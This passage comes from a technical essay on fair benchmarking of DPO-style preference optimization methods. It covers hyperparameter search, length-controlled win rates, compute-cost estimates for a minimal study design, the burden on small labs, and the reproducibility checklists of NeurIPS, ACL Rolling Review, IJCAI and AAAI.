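Choosing settings on separate data doesn't help much if the team uses the wrong measure. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes a separate search for each objective and model size, but the team chose settings by how often a model ranked the preferred answer higher in validation pairs. Tang and colleagues found that models can rank stored pairs no better than chance and still write better answers. Teams should choose settings by the kind of score that the paper reports, measured on different prompts.

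A paper should also plot each method's expected best score against the number of trials, as Dodge and colleagues proposed. Readers can then see which method scores best after four trials or after twenty-four, and use the result that matches the number of trials they can run.

Controlling for answer length can reverse a ranking, so readers may pick a different winner if they see only raw win rates and no answer lengths. In one of the set-ups in *ConfPO* (2025), R-DPO had a higher raw win rate than DPO (25.0 vs 23.9 percent) but a lower length-controlled one (21.9 vs 25.4 percent). R-DPO's answers were 73 percent longer.

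Distance from the reference model helps to show whether a new objective achieves anything that different DPO settings couldn't. In *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models with many settings and plotted their win rates against the probability they gave the preferred answers. The win rate first rose as that probability fell, then declined when it fell too far. A paper on a new objective could draw a similar plot for its method and DPO, using KL divergence from the reference model. If the points lie on the same curve, the new objective may only have moved the model to a better distance, which DPO could also reach. If the new method scores higher at every distance, the objective is probably useful.

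### What a minimal version costs

Early checkpoints make the search cheaper, because Mahadik and colleagues found that rankings after about 30 percent of training are a fair guide to the final ones. A team could start 12 settings for each method, pause them at 30 percent, finish the best three, and repeat the winner with four more seeds. The paused runs must follow the full schedule, so that the team can resume them. For each method, the total is

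$$12 \times 0.3 + 3 \times 0.7 + 4 = 9.7 \text{ full runs}$$

instead of 16 without the early cut. DPO, length-normalized DPO and the new method together need about 29 runs. Continued SFT, with four learning rates and four more seeds for the best one, adds at most the cost of eight more.

Mahadik and colleagues' nine DPO runs on UltraFeedback with an 8-billion-parameter model took 169 hours of H100 time, or about 19 hours each. Evaluating one checkpoint on all eleven of their benchmarks with two judge models took roughly an hour. At those rates, the design costs:

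| Part | H100 hours |
|---|---|
| Training three preference methods | 546 |
| Training continued SFT | 150 |
| Evaluating 65 checkpoints | 62 |
| Total | about 760 |

That would cost about \$2,300 at the \$3 an hour that Li assumed. The same design would cost roughly \$750 for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. A method with a new schedule also needs the two mixed combinations, which would add about 400 hours at 8 billion parameters. Five more seeds for each preference method would add about 300 hours and, together with more test prompts, would make it possible to detect a 2-point gain if the runs don't vary too much.

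The early cut is suitable for choosing among one method's settings but not for comparing methods, since a method that learns quickly may still end up worse. A small team also doesn't need sophisticated search software. In Mahadik and colleagues' simulations, adaptive search did no better than random search with a budget of about two full runs, though some adaptive methods helped with a budget of about sixteen full runs.

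### Does this favour rich laboratories?

Even \$2,300 is a lot for many students, and a convincing paper needs more than one model and dataset. If reviewers demanded the full standard for every paper, companies and well-funded institutes could end up developing most new methods, and a small group with a good idea might never publish it.

Current practice already favours rich laboratories. A team that can run 200 trials is likely to report a higher score than one that can run only 12, and readers usually can't tell how much of the difference comes from the extra trials. A plot of score against number of trials would let the smaller team compare results at 12 trials, where it has no disadvantage.

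Shared runs can also reduce the cost. Mahadik and colleagues released benchmark scores and training costs for checkpoints from all their Qwen3 and Llama runs, which took about 11,850 H100 hours. Anyone can use this data, without training a model, to test a way of choosing DPO's settings. The data is less useful as a baseline for a new objective because the release doesn't include the trained checkpoints. A team that built its own SFT model and copied the DPO scores would repeat the mistake that exaggerated TR-DPO's gains. A shared benchmark for new objectives would need the starting weights, several DPO seeds and the answers to every test prompt. A small group could then run only its own method.

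*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of how to choose pairs for online DPO, provides some of this material. The team released its code, judge prompts and configuration files for the whole experimental grid, and reported means and variances over several seeds.

Small teams can also make smaller claims. Results from three seeds on one model can support the claim that an idea is promising, but not that it beats DPO in general. Journals and conferences would have to accept such papers, along with careful reports that a method didn't work. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, now lists negative results among the contribution types authors can choose.

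### What conferences ask for

The NeurIPS checklist for 2026 covers several parts of this standard. NeurIPS asks authors how they chose their hyperparameters, what variation their error bars capture, and whether the project used more compute than the reported experiments, for example in failed runs. The organizers reject papers that leave out the checklist, but authors may answer "no" if they have a good reason, such as that computing error bars would take too much compute.

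ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for language-processing conferences, goes further on tuning. It asks authors to report the results of their hyperparameter search, avoid tuning on the test set, and say whether a score is a single run, a mean or a maximum. It also suggests reporting expected validation performance, the measure used to plot score against trials. In its *Reproducibility* guidelines for the 2026 conference, IJCAI asks for the number and range of values tried for each hyperparameter and how the authors chose among them, but submitting the form is optional. AAAI asks for the same information in its 2023 *Reproducibility Checklist*, and also for statistical tests.

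Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, agrees that researchers should check whether a randomized method gives stable results, but objects to the "statistics creep" in NeurIPS's checklist. The organizers asked for error bars in 2023, and in 2024 they also asked authors to state what the bars capture. The 2024 addition is worthwhile for preference optimization, because without it readers can't tell whether the bars reflect five training runs or five sets of answers from one model.

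NeurIPS, ACL Rolling Review and IJCAI don't ask whether the baselines had the same hyperparameter search as the new method. An author can try one configuration for DPO and 48 for the new objective, and still answer every question about tuning truthfully. Asking how many configurations the author tried for each method in the main comparison, including the baselines, would close this gap.
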